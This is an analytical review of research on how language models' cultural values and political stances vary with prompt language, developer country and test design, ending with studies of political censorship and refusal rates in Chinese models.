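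The re-test also has serious weaknesses. Its first experiment was meant to replace the three rating tasks on collectivism, but the sample question asks how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time. A model that values the group highly could give the same estimate as one that does not. In another experiment, the instructions told models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which would hide much of any difference between languages. A sample prompt also told models not to assume anything about cultural background. The re-test is therefore good evidence that the effect depends heavily on the task, but weak evidence that no effect exists.

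Sun and Wang sent their objections to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. They report that the journal declined the objections for not challenging the study's conclusions strongly enough.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, also found that the effect varies by task and model. They tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, running each task 100 times for every combination of model and language, a sample size chosen using Lu and colleagues' procedure. When the models explained why a colleague kept arriving late, Chinese prompts raised the rating for group-related causes from 2.93 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale. The change is very small, but in the direction Lu and colleagues would predict.

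In another task, the models had to choose which two of three things (such as a seagull, the sky and a dog) belonged together. In earlier research, East Asian participants more often paired the seagull with the sky, because the two are related, while Americans more often paired the two animals. A higher score means more pairing by relationship. GPT-4o scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, as Lu and colleagues would expect, but ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. These large, opposite effects cancel out in the averages, which are 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, so pooling the two models would wrongly suggest that language had no effect.

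### Why both findings can be true

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's answers change between languages, while *Made-in China, Thinking in America* measured which population the answers are closer to. A model can give more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English and still give less interdependent answers than most Chinese people. The language effect in the twenty-model study was small but went in the expected direction. The invented table above shows a more extreme case, in which one answer changes a great deal but the overall distance stays the same.

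Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 13 of the questions about justifiable actions, ten times each, in the languages the surveys had used in each country. The model's answers varied substantially by language but still matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

The effect of language depended on the subject. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around the views typical of rich Western countries, whatever the language. Its answers condemned tax cheating and bribery almost completely in nearly every language. On political violence, its answers varied more from country to country than people's own answers did, so changing the language can also create differences that don't exist between the populations.

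### Native language and stated country

A user who writes in Hindi is probably from India, so a model that answers differently in Hindi could be responding to the language or to an inference about where the user lives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separates these two explanations in an April 2026 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models responded to ten personal dilemmas, including one from a newly married woman whose husband expected her to give up her career and one from someone who felt no connection with the spouse their family had chosen.

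The dilemmas appeared in four versions: in English with no country named, in the user's native language, in the native language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. The test covered ten countries and produced 840 answers. Two model graders scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

The clearest test of language is to compare the two prompt versions that name a country. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist when the prompt was in the native language, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Both effects are small, and their statistical significance is borderline at best after correcting for testing three models.

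Naming the user's country seemed to matter more. Compared with English prompts that named no country, prompts that named one made Gemini's advice more collectivist by 1.2 standard deviations and GPT-5.4's by about 0.6. The estimate for Claude was similar to GPT-5.4's, but its margin of error includes zero. The grading also has a flaw, because the graders' instructions named the user's country. A grader might score the same advice differently if told the user was Indian rather than American. The comparison between languages largely avoids this problem, since the country stays the same.

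The audit's main claim is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was largest in Nigeria, while in Japan the advice was less individualist than local values. The 0.76 figure isn't reliable. Jeripity Venkata calculated it by converting each country's survey averages to the same five-point scale, and several of the converted averages are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. A country's average could reach the end of a survey scale only if everyone gave the same extreme answer, so something probably went wrong in the conversion. The audit also identifies question 45 as the survey's divorce question, but Vicario and colleagues list divorce as question 185.

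The scores for the advice itself don't depend on these conversions. Across all countries, one grader gave the answers an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for encouraging personal autonomy. It's reasonable to conclude that the models strongly favoured personal choice, but the audit can't show how far their advice was from what people in each country believe.

### Claude's survey answers and its advice

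Pourdavood put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, first as survey questions and then as requests for advice. For example, a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a parent's question about what to do after their 19-year-old son came out as gay. Pourdavood chose questions that countries disagree on most, so the results don't describe Claude's values in general.

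Claude answered each survey question five times at temperature 1, and its answers barely varied. They correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77. "Western" therefore describes Claude's answers better than "American", at least on these questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* couldn't have detected this, because it compared models only with Americans and Chinese people.

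On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. The scale ends at 10, so an average of 9.02 suggests that many people in that country gave the same answer as Claude. Pourdavood describes such positions as ones that no human population holds, which makes them sound more extreme than they are.

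Pourdavood added a line naming one of 12 countries to the requests for advice. The countries ranged from Sweden to Bangladesh but didn't include China. The advice implied the same position in three quarters of the comparisons. When the position changed, it moved towards the named country's views 60% of the time. Most answers presented several views but leaned towards one, and only 3.5% left the matter to the user's own culture or values. On gender and family, 80% of answers gave a clear recommendation.

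Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 graded the advice, so the grader may share the biases of the model it graded. A human coder checked 40 answers and agreed closely with its grades, but Pourdavood notes that the coder also had a Western perspective. Pourdavood may have found so little response to a stated country partly because this grader received only the survey question, its scale and Claude's answer, whereas the graders' instructions in the April audit named the user's country. The two studies also used different versions of Claude, and the audit's estimate for Claude was too uncertain to contradict Pourdavood's.

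The survey instructions had more effect on how often Claude answered than on which answers it gave. When Pourdavood removed the system prompt that told Claude to pick the option closest to its view, refusals rose from 15% to 44% of responses. On the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the prompt, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98.

### Weaknesses of cultural questionnaires

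The order of the options can affect a model's choice. If a model tends to pick the last option, asking it 20 times with the options in the same order will repeat the error. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, the published prompt for the moral questionnaire lists the options from "Does not describe me at all" to "Describes me extremely well". The rescaling would cancel a uniform lean towards one end, but not a tendency to choose extreme answers. Reversing the options in half of the runs is a better check. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to a prompt's format moved models' answers by more than people's answers differ between cultures.

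Requiring a model to answer with a number creates another problem, because people often pick a middle value when they feel torn, whereas a model can express the same doubt only if it has room to explain its answer. When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally want to feel various calm, pleasant emotions, it gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs. They suggest that post-training had trained it to sound positive, which would conceal any cultural preference.

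Requests for advice are closer than survey questions to what users send, and Contreras's comparison of self-descriptions with behaviour is a reason to trust them more. But a grader has to turn the advice into a number. Pourdavood's grader never gave more than 9 on a ten-point scale, although Claude often chose 10 in the survey. Claude's advice may have been milder than its survey answers, or the grader may have avoided the top of the scale.

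Translation can create a false difference between languages. If the Chinese word for "justifiable" is slightly stronger than the English one, a model's ratings could fall in Chinese without any change in the values they express. Vicario and colleagues reduced this problem by using the surveys' own translations, so that people and models responded to the same words. Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate for the dilemmas, which makes an effect of only 0.14 points less certain.

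National averages are a crude standard. On the moral questionnaire in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, which shows how poorly an average can represent the people it summarises. The study's conclusion still holds, because all twenty models leaned further towards the Americans than this average did. Language is also an imperfect guide to nationality. Vicario and colleagues use Mandarin for mainland China, Taiwan and Macao, but a single set of Mandarin answers can't match all three populations where they disagree.

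It isn't obvious that a model should match a national average. Pourdavood points out that people who believe in universal principles would want Claude to give the same advice everywhere, while those who put more weight on cultural difference would see this as a failure to consider users' circumstances. Both groups would have to consider users who disagree with most of their compatriots. For example, a model that matched Nigeria's average view of homosexuality could give harmful advice to a gay student in Lagos.

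## Political positions by developer's country and by prompt language

Chinese and American models gave similar answers on surveys of moral values. Political subjects are a harder test, because governments and companies care how a model describes a dissident or a territorial dispute. The title of Buyl and colleagues' study makes the strongest claim, that large language models reflect the ideology of their creators. "Creators" could mean a company, the country where it is based or that country's government, and the evidence for these readings varies greatly.

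### Descriptions of political figures

In a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, Buyl and colleagues wanted to avoid asking models for opinions, because answers to direct political questions change with the wording. They selected 3,991 people from Pantheon, a database of notable people drawn from Wikipedia. More than half are politicians or military figures, and none was born before 1850 or died before 1920. In late 2024 they asked 19 models from eight countries about these people, in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported.

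In the first stage, the model received a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In the second stage, the same model read its response in a new conversation and rated the writer's view of Snowden on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". In the published example, Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

Buyl and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They labelled each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union, using 61 tags adapted from a project that codes party manifestos. The average rating of everyone with the same tag shows how favourably a model describes people known for that position. Because each model rated its own text, a difference between languages may partly reflect how the model rates text in each language.

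Western models were relatively favourable to people who stood for human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly critical of China's opponents. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, but there were only two, Jais and Silma.

The language of the prompt had similar effects. When prompted in Chinese, models rated supporters of the Chinese state higher and its critics lower. When prompted in Russian, they were more critical of the West. Their answers in English, French and Spanish resembled one another and were more favourable to environmentalism and multiculturalism.

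These two sets of results partly overlap. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so it affects the Russian average but not the Spanish one. The study's most striking comparison also varies both the developer's country and the prompt language. American models asked in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models asked in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This gives a good idea of how differently users in Boston and Beijing might see the same person described, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the developer.

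Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Among Chinese models asked in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to people associated with economic strategy and central planning. These two models also differed the most within the Chinese group in how they treated the United States and Europe compared with China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well internationally.

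That explanation is plausible but untested. Qwen's international lean may depend on the method, since a smaller model from the same generation clearly favoured China in Bladon and Bent's forced choices.

Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people who supported national sovereignty and self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Someone going by the companies' public reputations probably wouldn't have predicted this grouping.

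Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify what caused any of these differences. In an interview with Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects may be "relatively small when considered in isolation". He argued that they could still matter because so many people use these models.

### Origin and language in 36,000 writing requests

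In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) varied the developer's country and the prompt language separately. They grouped about 13,400 news articles by subject and chose 60 issues from them, 30 about China from American news outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese ones. They inserted each issue into 100 realistic requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", with three framings and in two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts. Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) answered all of them.

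Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer as a refusal or as one of five stances, from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable. Lim and Röttger chose this model because its labels came closest to human labels on a sample of 500 answers and it performed about equally well in both languages. Its developer, Google, is American but made none of the four tested models.

The table below summarises their results. Each figure is the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, so a negative number means unfavourable answers were more common.

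| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | -22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | -27.8 | -10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -18.0 | +23.2 | -5.5 | -13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | -14.3 | +28.2 | -5.8 | -16.1 |

When prompted in English, all four models wrote unfavourably about China more often than favourably, and the Chinese models were only about 9 points more favourable than the American ones. In Chinese, the gap grew to about 24 points. Prompt language had a larger effect than the developer's country. Switching from English to Chinese made the American models 26 points more favourable on average and the Chinese models 42 points more favourable. GPT-4o-mini was far more favourable to China in Chinese than DeepSeek was in English.

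To compare the influence of prompt language and developer's country across all issues, Lim and Röttger used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes become more different. The average was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, a statistically significant but not large difference. Language tended to matter more on issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the country's response to COVID-19, while the developer's country tended to matter more on issues about the United States. However, American and Chinese models differed most on sensitive Chinese subjects, including Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs.

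Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. However, the American models became more favourable on American issues when prompted in Chinese, which doesn't fit the second half of that conclusion. Some of these issues are also hard to interpret. For example, one is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a favourable answer on that issue is hardly pro-American. The figures for China are easier to interpret, although American editors' choice of stories may have made unfavourable answers more likely.

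Other studies also found that the language of the prompt matters. *Red AI?* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 was more positive about China in Chinese and about the United States in English. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty, and 15 took measurably different positions in Chinese and English. Ko judged that several Western models did worse in Chinese and suggests that Chinese-language training data could be the cause. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and so has a stake in the dispute.

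### Votes at the United Nations

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether models take on their home governments' views by checking whether American models vote roughly as the United States does at the United Nations, and Chinese models roughly as China does. The test used 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025 without unanimous support. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek read each resolution and answered with one word, for support, abstention or opposition. Chupilkin instructed them to judge the content alone and not to represent any country.

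Chupilkin placed the models and countries on a single line using a method from international relations research. Each voter, whether a model or a country, has a position θ, and each resolution has a number β that measures how strongly votes on it depend on position. A voter's inclination to support a resolution is β × θ plus random variation, and two thresholds for that resolution divide the inclinations into no, abstain and yes. The method therefore gives little weight to a resolution that voters support regardless of their position. Resolutions that come up repeatedly keep the scale comparable from year to year.

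For 2001 to 2025, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to Russia, with GPT-5 0.25 units from Russia and 2.41 from the United States. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, was closest to France.

The "closest to Russia" result is less dramatic than it sounds. On a simpler measure that counts how often two voters agree, the three American models were closest to China. Many countries that are not Russian allies also support most adopted resolutions; Mexico supports 93% of them. Governments sometimes vote strategically, and a model judging only the text would not be expected to reproduce those votes. For example, all four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food that passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States voting against it.

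DeepSeek's result may come partly from a general tendency to oppose resolutions. It opposed 45% of all resolutions and 47% of the 2,104 that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported. GPT-5 supported 97% of all resolutions and 96% of this group. Each model also answered each resolution only once.

The study is good evidence against the idea that a model copies its home government's foreign policy. It is weaker evidence against Buyl and colleagues' conclusions, since an American technology company's views needn't match the State Department's. Most UN resolutions also concern topics, such as rural poverty or decolonisation, on which a Chinese developer has little reason to control its model's answers.

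### Nine models on 24 disputes

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir, Crimea and the Aegean islands. DeepSeek sided with Beijing on all five questions about China. It was the only model to do so on minority rights, human rights in Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Mistral and Gemini also supported China's rule over Tibet, and Mistral also supported its construction of artificial islands.

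On most other subjects, the developer's country made little visible difference. The nine models gave the same answer to 11 of the 24 direct questions. All nine models, including those from American companies, answered that American foreign policy is imperialist.

Alali and colleagues then tried to change the models' positions by reversing the question, presenting the opposing argument, presenting arguments for both sides, or translating the question into a language of the countries involved. Models kept the same position in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and changed it at least once in the other 98. Grok-3-mini changed its position on 5 issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the models ran at a high temperature and the researchers tested each position with at least a dozen prompts.

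Changing the prompt language was the most effective method, and models tended to support the side whose language was used. Alali and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from pretraining data, but their test can't establish that, because post-training could also affect a model's behaviour differently across languages. They report that models almost always took a side, but many of their questions named only two sides to choose from.

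### Left and right in quizzes and referendums

Most political tests of models measure left and right within a democracy, and the choice of test can change the result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models clustered narrowly to the left of the parliament's centre. Whether a model came from China, the United States or elsewhere didn't predict its position (p = 0.872).

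Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums. Gemini refused nearly all of them in the main condition, so the analysis covers the other eight. On the quiz, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the quiz didn't predict whether it would vote with the left or the right. Some of the shift comes from replacing four possible answers with yes or no, but Barmettler argues that this can't explain the change in direction.

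Another possible explanation for the centrist results is that GPT-5.4's training data included many of the referendum results. The votes took place between March 2021 and March 2026, the prompts gave their dates, and the model matched the outcome of 47 of the 48, including all but one of the close ones. If centrist parties usually back the winning side, a model that reproduces the results will look centrist. *Uncovering political bias in large language models* used votes in parliaments and still found left-leaning or centrist tendencies, with a negative bias towards right-conservative parties, so testing models on real decisions instead of principles doesn't always remove the lean to the left.

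The prompt language affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of the referendums, and Mistral did so on 50%. The Swiss government wrote the texts in all four languages, so poor machine translation can't be the cause.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) found similar instability with the Political Compass, a popular online test that uses 62 statements to place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Five models took the test four times each in English, Spanish and French. The developer's country was again a poor predictor of a model's position, since all five were on the economic left in every language and Qwen-2.5, the only Chinese model, was the furthest left in English.

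The order of the models was less stable. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five swapped places when the test language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of the swaps mean little because the two models scored almost the same in English, but others reflect large shifts. On the economic axis, where negative scores are left-wing, GPT-3.5 moved right from -5.65 in English to -0.87 in French, while GPT-5.2 moved left from -5.71 to -7.43.

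Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with new machine translations to check whether the official translations had caused the shifts. Of the 13 shifts that had held up when they varied the mix of questions, 12 also held up with the new translations. They also note that Weeber and colleagues, using another questionnaire, found very few differences across five Western European languages, so prompt language doesn't always have a large effect.

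In a side experiment, the models answered as supporters of five Argentine political currents, among them Peronists and libertarians. Qwen's positions did not shift reliably with the prompt language when it had no persona, but they did with four of the five personas. Mistral Large's positions shifted reliably only without a persona. A language effect measured without a persona may therefore not apply when a user asks the model to argue as a Peronist.

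### Why three tests can disagree about one model

Suppose a model tends to support redistribution in principle but avoids endorsing changes to the law. On a political compass test, it agrees that the rich should pay more tax and scores as left-wing. In a voting quiz, it opposes a specific wealth tax and scores further right. When a user asks for a report on the same tax, it sets out both sides and a grader rates the report neutral. The same model gets three different results because each test measures a different part of its behaviour.

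Some of the disagreement comes from which answers a test permits. In Lim and Röttger's writing task, 43% to 67% of answers were neutral, depending on the model, but the Political Compass has no neutral option. A tendency to answer yes or no regardless of the proposal can also look like ideology. In Barmettler's referendums, Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. The same tendency would make Grok look right-wing in a quiz made up mostly of progressive proposals and left-wing in one made up mostly of conservative proposals.

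The way a test is scored can also mislead. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the Political Compass's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that random answers average out at the centre of the compass, so a weak model whose answers barely depend on the statements can look moderate. A model that agrees with everything can end up near an edge, because the formula treats agreement as a political position. They then gave eight models the test in 300 variations, which covered 14 languages and different instructions and answer formats. All three factors changed the scores substantially, as did letting a model write out its reasoning before it chose an answer.

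Free writing is closer to ordinary use, but its results depend on the grader and the choice of subjects. Disagreement between these tests doesn't make any of them wrong, but a score from one test shouldn't be treated as a measure of the model's politics as a whole.

### Which version of the creators claim survives

The claim is best supported on subjects that the developer's government treats as sensitive. Chinese models are more favourable to Beijing than American models on Tibet and Xinjiang, for example, and the gap tends to be wider when the prompt is in Chinese. This result appears both in free writing and in answers to direct questions. It also fits the pattern of refusals on Chinese politics, though the two may have different causes.

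The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that a model reflects the general politics of its developer's country. Chinese models answer Western political quizzes much as American models do, and American models' answers conflict with US positions at the UN. Models from different companies do differ, as Gemini and Grok show, but nobody has established that these differences come from the developers' beliefs. They could also come from the training data or the company's target market.

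The language of the prompt can outweigh even the tendency described by the narrow version, as GPT-4o-mini's answers in Chinese show. Researchers can test the narrow version on a new Chinese model, which should differ from its American competitors on questions about Tibet but hardly at all on questions about a Swiss minimum wage.

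## Tests of political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese and American models differ most on subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and several groups have built tests around those subjects alone. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. A test records only a model's answers, so it cannot show by itself that a fact is missing because of the government. The testers' interests also matter, because Pan and Xu are academics but most of the later tests come from companies with commercial interests or from the American government.

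### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu drew their questions from events that earlier researchers had found the Chinese government censoring on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015.

They put the questions to nine models in 100 separate conversations per model, though they couldn't get that many from Baidu's Ernie Bot at every setting and tested it only in Chinese. Each conversation contained every question once, in random order. The four Chinese models were Ernie Bot, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from early 2025. The other five were Meta's Llama 2, an "uncensored" version of it, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. All nine models are now several generations old.

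When Pan and Xu asked political questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The highest rate among the American models was 2.8%, from the uncensored version of Llama.

The second measure was answer length. BaiChuan's answers were the shortest, averaging 172 characters. The Chinese models still wrote less on average than the other models after Pan and Xu removed the refusals, so short refusals don't account for the whole gap.

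The third measure was the share of completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that lack the key parts of a correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to say that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. The two groups overlap on this measure. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek but only 8.32% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the 6% to 10% range of OpenAI's models.

Pan and Xu sort these inaccurate answers into three patterns. In refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one and that everyone should obey the law. In avoidance, the model leaves out the central fact, as in the answer on internet control that never mentioned the Great Firewall. In fabrication, the model invents false information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the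 Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Fabrication is the weakest evidence of deliberate control, because models also invent things when their training data contains little text on a subject. Censorship could still be an indirect cause if it made that text scarce.

### Why Pan and Xu suspect regulation

Pan and Xu argue that censored Chinese text, weaker technology and different customer tastes can't fully explain the gap between Chinese and American models, because the gap narrowed only a little when they asked in English but shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive questions. They used their own judgement to pick those 30 questions, which exclude dissidents and repression, and confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each. The Chinese models' answers to these questions were also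 about as long as the American models' answers.

Release dates also suggest that regulation may have increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. American models' refusal rates changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

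They also quote the Chinese internet regulator's account of its 2025 campaign against AI abuse, according to which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the companies 360 and DeepInsight got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This account is more direct evidence of political enforcement than the campaign's totals of products and posts.

Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown causation, because no company offers two versions of the same model, one subject to the law and one not. Their results also can't separate the effect of the 2023 rules from the effect of the caution Chinese internet firms had learned long before.

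The test may also understate what users in China experience, because Pan and Xu mostly queried the models through APIs. When they tried the consumer products by hand, they found that a sensitive question could end the conversation or put the user's account at risk. Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of subject and then erased the conversation from the user's history.

Both researchers disclose shareholdings, Pan in Google, Amazon and Nvidia and Xu in Microsoft, and state that these did not influence the work. Xu's holding is the most relevant because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The closest thing to a replication covers only one newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that a company called Interpretic AI asked it the same 145 questions in Chinese. A model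 grader judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (86.7%) to be censored. Interpretic didn't name the grader or say whether any person checked its verdicts. The company also released a modified version of Qwen with the censorship removed, so it benefits from a high figure for the original.

American chatbots also refuse questions about some political leaders. In *The Silence of the LLMs*, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh compared ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Bard refused questions about Vladimir Putin far more often in Russian than in English. The developer is the same in both languages, so its country of origin can't explain the difference. Google may have been worried about false information or pressure from Russia, but the answers alone don't show which. A high refusal rate on one leader is therefore poor evidence of a government order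 without comparisons like Pan and Xu's.

### Newer models refuse less and endorse more

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) is a much more recent study for the evaluation company Vals AI. It tested more than twenty models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, and more often endorsed the official position. DeepSeek's latest model, however, refused many of the questions.

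Some Chinese models also criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and referred to documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academics. Some models from outside China occasionally repeated Chinese government narratives.

If companies followed China's 2025 national standard, newer models should refuse less often and behave more similarly in Chinese and English. Refusals seem to have fallen in models other than DeepSeek's, although nobody has shown that the standard is the reason. Models still respond differently depending on the language. Most, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the difference was much larger in the Chinese models.

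Ozerov scores each model from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. Vals AI therefore chose where the midpoint, zero, lies.

The way a test counts refusals can change a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gives 30 pro-China answers, scored +1 each, and 10 critical ones, scored -1 each. If refusals count as 0, the average is (30 - 10) / 100 = 0.2. If they are excluded, it is (30 - 10) / 40 = 0.5, and if they count as +1, it is (60 + 30 - 10) / 100 = 0.8. Vals AI's chart lets readers choose among these three methods, and the choice matters most for a model like DeepSeek's.

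Models were slightly more favourable to China in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, than in the Traditional characters of Hong Kong and Taiwan. The difference was much larger in a multiple-choice version of the test. Mistranslation is an unlikely cause, because the Simplified and Traditional texts are so close. A model might infer from the script where the user lives, or it might have learned different politics from the text available in each script.

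To test the first possibility, Ozerov added a system prompt saying the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Naming the United States generally reduced the lean towards China, and some models were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China. Similarly, in the audit of personal advice, naming a user's country seemed to matter more than the language.

Forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and models more often reasoned about what response the test expected, which is a good reason to prefer free answers as a guide to ordinary use. Ozerov also ran Chinese models inside agent software, which lets a model carry out a task in steps using tools. In two coding programs of this kind, the models typically refused less, gave official positions less often and showed a weaker overall lean. This may be because the software's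 own instructions act as a deployment context and make the exchange look like technical work.

Vals AI evaluates models commercially, and it presents the study as help for companies and governments choosing one. Other researchers have also found that prompting in Chinese has this effect, but the results on script and agent software still need to be replicated independently.

### Aleph Alpha's 967 questions

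The German company Aleph Alpha published a test two weeks before Vals AI's, with less favourable results for Chinese models. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that Aleph Alpha used 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Taiwan and Xinjiang. A grading system distinguished balanced responses from those that repeated the party's position, evaded the question or refused to answer. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced responses only 17% to 41% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, which fits Vals AI's finding that a DeepSeek model refuses unusually often.

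The figures depend on what the grader accepts as balanced. Only 70% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers were graded balanced, though there is no obvious reason why the other 30% would follow Beijing's line. The figure for Mistral Small, a French model, was 92%. Most of the Chinese models' answers to general questions unrelated to China were balanced.

Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Fortune (2026) described its deal with the Canadian company Cohere as a sign of a counterweight to the United States and China. Aleph Alpha therefore profits if customers distrust Chinese models, as Jarvis AI also notes. However, it published its method and example answers, so others can check its work.

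Aleph Alpha found the Chinese Communist Party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model made by the American company Nvidia. It attributed this to the training data, because DeepSeek and Qwen had generated about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples. That is less than 0.04% of the data, so the explanation should be tested by removing those examples and training the model again.

There is also evidence that censorship does not always transfer to a model trained on a censored model's output. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused to answer sensitive questions or gave whitewashed answers. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. CTGT sells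 models trained this way, although it says the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models.

### The American government's evaluations

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

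The underlying rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. These percentages aren't comparable with Aleph Alpha's, because Aleph Alpha counts a refusal or an evasion as a failure to give a balanced answer, and a model can refuse or evade a question without repeating any talking point.

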